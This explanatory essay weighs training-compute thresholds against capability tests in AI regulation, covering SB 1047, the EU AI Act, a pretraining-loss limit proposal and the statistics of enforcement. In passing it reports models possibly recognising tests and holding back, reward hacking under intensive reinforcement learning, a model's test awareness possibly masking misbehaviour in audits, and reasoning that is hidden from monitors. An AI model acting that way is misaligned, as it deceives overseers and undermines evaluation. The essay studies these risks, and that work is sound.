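Measured capability is usually a better guide to danger than training compute. GPT-5 was clearly stronger than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute, so a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put the heavier precautions on the weaker model. Even proposals to slow AI development usually aim ultimately at capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers build AI above a specified capability level. Limiting compute is one way to do that.

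Capability tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do the task, however much compute its training took. If it fails, it may still be able to do the task, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have recognised the test and held back. This problem is growing, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluator METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

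Nobody can test a model before it exists, either, so any precautions during training still have to depend largely on planned compute.

### When the law depends on compute or chips

Suppose an international agreement caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. One developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP with excellent methods, another uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP with mediocre ones, and their models get the same scores. Only the second developer has broken the agreement, but an outsider who has only the scores can't tell which one did. Scores are even weaker evidence that a company has violated a chip ban, because a violation depends on what hardware the company obtained and how.

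A developer that kept to the compute limit has complied with the current rule, however good its model is. If the two models are equally dangerous, that is a reason for lawmakers to write a different rule that treats them alike.

### California's equivalence clause

California lawmakers tried to write such a rule. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, in February 2024. Early versions covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. A regulator applying the second test wouldn't have had to infer compute from performance, because similar performance was itself a legal criterion.

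The argument for the clause was good. Without it, a developer could avoid the law's duties by reaching the same capability with a tenth of the compute, even though the public would face an equally capable model.

Critics objected that the clause would cover more and more small developers, because its standard was fixed to 2024 while training methods kept improving. Ho and colleagues' efficiency estimates show how quickly this could happen. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, matching a 2024 model of 10^26 FLOP would take about 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP in 2028. At Heim and Koessler's price, the chip time would cost about $54,000, compared with $70 million in 2024. Even with only a threefold fall each year, it would cost under $900,000. The clause would then have covered start-ups and university groups, which a high compute threshold is supposed to exempt.

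Developers would also have had trouble applying it. The first model in Epoch AI's database with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025, so in 2024 they had no public example of the performance they were supposed to compare their models with.

By the summer of 2024, lawmakers had removed the equivalence clause and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. This made the bill easier to apply but narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which became law a year later, has a threshold of 10^26 operations and no equivalence clause.

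### Designation in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and how many businesses and other users it has. The list also includes training compute, which the Commission may estimate from cost, training time or energy use.

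A developer above the threshold can also use capability evidence to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception and doesn't present systemic risks. The compute figure therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make a case about capability.

This matters most for models near the European compute threshold, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pretraining fell just short of it. To rely on the presumption, the Commission would have to show that other work that counts toward the threshold, such as reinforcement learning, made up the shortfall. It could instead designate the model based on the model's test results and reach in Europe.

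Designation is slower than applying a numerical threshold, though. The Commission has to give reasons for each decision, and the developer can contest it or later ask for a reassessment. A threshold applies to every developer at once, without the Commission having to examine each model first.

### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, developers began to argue about a third measure besides compute and finished capability: pretraining loss, which researchers often express as perplexity (the loss is the logarithm of perplexity). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to compare developers' models. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

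Pachocki argues for loss because he thinks most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, loss tracks the source of the progress. 机器之心 summarises further advantages: loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and can give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

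A loss limit also avoids one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. A developer that finds a better pretraining method can build a stronger model without using more compute, but the model's loss will usually fall, so a loss limit would account for the improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who doubted that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it better than compute alone for this reason.

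Under a loss limit, chip-hours would no longer settle whether a developer had complied. An inspector would need access to the pretrained model and a common set of test text that no developer had trained on. OpenAI measured its published figures on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain note, and Anthropic used other data, so the companies' figures can't be compared directly. Pachocki lists this problem among the difficulties of his proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it minor because a reasonable third party could make a shared test set fairly easily.

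### What METR found in OpenAI's figures

A limit on loss works best if a given fall in loss always means roughly the same gain in capability, which METR's analysis of OpenAI's models gives reason to doubt. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that loss had recently begun to fall faster, but indices of capability showed no matching acceleration. A limit based on the older relationship between loss and capability could therefore have stopped developers at a different level of capability than its designers intended.

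According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note of December 5, 2026: models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a higher loss could then be closer in benchmark performance to one with a lower loss than their losses suggest, if it gained more from reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the simpler possibility that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

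### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

One problem with a limit based on loss is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Its reasoning model o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

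Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, perhaps unintentionally. 机器之心 reports several of his examples, including changing how the size of the training steps shrinks near the end of pretraining and adding a second training objective. Such changes could raise the measured loss without making the model any worse after reinforcement learning. The developer would lose almost nothing by making them, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

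Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If a limit stopped developers from improving pretraining, they could apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models instead. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developer didn't intend, and more intense training makes the problem worse. As evidence, Anthropic published results from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may just have behaved better during the audit.

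OpenAI's strongest reply is that better pretraining is also dangerous. It found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but argues that the models used as monitors will improve too, and that uncontrolled reinforcement learning is the greater risk. Neither company has published evidence that settles which danger is larger.

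Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki named advances outside pretraining as one of the challenges for his proposal, and he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would do some of the testing, including on unreleased models. Under either plan, a regulator would learn more from access to the models than from an estimate of their training compute.

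### The AI Futures Project's analysis

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, think a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They analyse a simple version in which developers pause the training of models with lower loss for at least a few months.

Their clearest example of gaming is a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would assign that text zero probability. An auditor would spot that trick immediately. To catch subtler ones, someone would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may sometimes be unclear whether gaming has occurred, for example when a company switches to a new training objective for good reasons.

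They worry more about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. Researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stopped the company from using. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues answer that a delay is still worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time did good, and that governments might lift the limit gradually or not at all.

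They also suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a lasting slowdown would have to restrict more than loss. They still support the proposal because the companies could amend a shared standard once it existed.

The group's preferred measure caps the share of compute that developers use to make AI more capable, not the compute of any single training run. Dean and Larsen propose a cap of 15% and roughly estimate that imposing it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI very rapidly improves AI) by a year. Benchmark scores couldn't show whether a company had kept to the cap, because fast progress could come from cheating or from a good idea. The proposal therefore depends on audited records.

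### The case for a threshold of 10^25

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, concluded from this that California's threshold of 10^26 is too high. He argued that it can miss capable models and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. IT之家 reports that Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, the California law that sets the threshold, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026.

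His best argument is that a threshold should fall as methods improve, since the same capability takes less compute each year. The proposal is also more credible because it would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. It would spare most of the start-ups and universities that the SB 1047 clause could eventually have covered, because it applies to large developers.

However, a lower threshold would cover many ordinary models as well as the dangerous ones. Kumar and Manning forecast that a regulator might have more than 100 models to deal with by the end of 2028. The new threshold would also go out of date in the same way as the old one. McCandlish himself says regulators should also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research.

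A lower threshold would make it easier to show that today's largest models are covered. Suppose an analyst estimates that a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of three. There is about a 15% chance that it is above 10^26 FLOP, but about a 99% chance that it is above 10^25. With the lower threshold, the uncertain cases would be smaller models, which more companies can train and which are easier to hide.

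The disclosure also worries supporters of international compute limits, who rely on monitoring large clusters. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov argued that the seriousness of the problem depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but the example shows why someone designing a compute cap also needs capability evidence to decide where to set the cap and when to lower it.

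### From an estimate to a probability

Suppose a law applies above 10^26 FLOP and an analyst estimates that a developer used 2 × 10^26. How likely is it that the run crossed the threshold? If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the answer is:

chance of crossing = Φ(ln(estimate / threshold) / σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and σ is the size of a typical error. If the 90% interval extends a factor of f in each direction, then σ = ln(f) / 1.645. When f is 10, σ is 1.40. The estimate is twice the threshold, so the result is Φ(ln(2) / 1.40) = Φ(0.50), or 69%.

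This calculation assumes a flat prior, meaning that before seeing the estimate, the analyst considered a total between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP just as likely as one between 10^26 and 10^27. Often the analyst knows more. The last column of the table assumes that the analyst already expected a total of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of three, based on similar models.

| 90% interval of the estimate | Chance of crossing, flat prior | Chance of crossing, prior of 5 × 10^25 |
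|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 10 | 69% | 23% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 85% | 50% |
| Within 30% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When an estimate is imprecise, the answer depends largely on the analyst's prior. Two honest analysts with different priors could look at the same benchmark scores and put the chance at 69% and 23%. They would agree if they had an estimate from good hardware records, which can be accurate to within 30%.

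Systematic error also matters. Most outside estimates that analysts could check were too high. If estimates of this kind average twice the true figure, the analyst should halve this one to 10^26 FLOP. With a flat prior, the chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold is then 50%, however narrow the interval.

### A question, a demand for records or a penalty

How sure a regulator should be depends on what it plans to do. It should act if the expected harm of leaving a violation alone exceeds the expected harm of acting against a developer that complied. The minimum probability is:

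cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of missing a violation)

How much harm each mistake does is a matter of judgement, but invented ratios show how the evidence needed depends on the action. A letter asking how much compute a model took is a small burden on an innocent developer. If missing a violation is 19 times as bad as sending a needless letter, a 5% chance of a violation justifies sending one. A demand for logs and invoices takes more of the developer's time and exposes trade secrets. If missing a violation is three times as bad as making a needless demand, the regulator should require a 25% chance before making one. If a wrongful fine is 19 times as bad as a missed violation, it should require a 95% chance before imposing one.

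On these figures, an estimate within a factor of 10 justifies a question under either prior in the table. It also justifies a demand for records under the flat prior, but falls just short under the other. An estimate within a factor of three justifies the demand under both priors. Only the estimate within 30% justifies a penalty, and the other two fall well short.

The legal standard may be lower than this for demanding information and higher for imposing a penalty. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission must explain why it needs the information, but it doesn't have to show that a violation is likely. In an ordinary US civil case, the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, which 69% appears to satisfy. But courts have often refused to find against a defendant on general odds alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), an unidentified bus had forced a driver off the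 road, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that favourable mathematical chances were not enough without evidence about the particular bus. An estimate from benchmarks has a similar weakness because it is based on how much compute other developers needed for similar scores, whereas a job log is evidence about the particular run.

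The figure of over 99.9% accounts only for errors in the calculation. If there is a 2% chance that the log mistakenly assigns another team's jobs to the run, the regulator can't be much more than 98% sure. The regulator therefore has to check the records as well as the arithmetic before imposing a penalty.

Capability evidence is useful again once the records arrive, as a check on them. Suppose the records indicate that the run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, within 30%, while the benchmark estimate was 2 × 10^26. If the benchmark estimate was accurate only to within a factor of 10, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time, and the regulator can close the case. If it was accurate to within a factor of three, that would happen only about 4% of the time, and the regulator should ask about distillation, better training methods and clusters missing from the records.

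### False accusations and missed violations

A regulator with only outside estimates could avoid most false accusations by acting only when it was 95% sure of a violation. The table shows how high an estimate would have to be to meet that standard, assuming a flat prior. It also shows how many real violations the regulator would catch under this rule if every violator had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| 90% interval of the estimate | Estimate needed for 95% confidence (FLOP) | Violations caught |
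|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 10 | 10^27 | 13% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 27% |
| Within 30% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 99.7% |

With an imprecise method, a strict standard of proof lets most violators go. A looser standard catches more of them but also leads to more false accusations. If the regulator acted on every estimate above 10^26 FLOP, a method accurate to a factor of 10 would catch 69% of these violators, but it would also accuse 31% of developers that had used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

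An enforcer that estimated compute from test scores would make most of its false accusations against efficient developers. DeepSeek would have faced one if officials had judged V3's cluster by the model's scores. A developer that used a great deal of compute for a disappointing model, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4.5, would tend to escape detection. Developers would therefore have a reason to hide efficient training methods.

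Some advocates of a slowdown would rather be too strict than too lenient. For example, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) holds that when a company sorts its computing into work that does and doesn't advance AI, wrongly counting work as advancing AI is better than wrongly excluding it. That is reasonable for sorting, where wrongly counted work uses up part of the company's allowance, but the same preference would be hard to defend for fines or criminal charges.

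Regulators can miss fewer violators and penalise fewer honest developers if they use rough estimates to decide whom to ask for records, and the records to decide whom to penalise. Suppose 100 developers each report that they stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but only 90 did. Those 90 used 5 × 10^25 and the other 10 used 2 × 10^26. A regulator has benchmark estimates accurate to a factor of 10 and demands records from every developer whose estimate is above 10^26. It sends about 35 demands, 28 to honest developers and seven to violators. If it lowers the cutoff to 3 × 10^25, it finds nine of the 10 violators, but about 58 honest developers have to hand over their logs. Almost none of those honest developers would face a penalty, provided the records are complete and accurate to within 30%.

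This approach fails when nobody can obtain the hardware records, and testing a foreign lab's model more thoroughly won't replace them. A US official who suspects a Chinese lab does better to question the chipmakers, resellers and cloud companies that can be compelled to answer.
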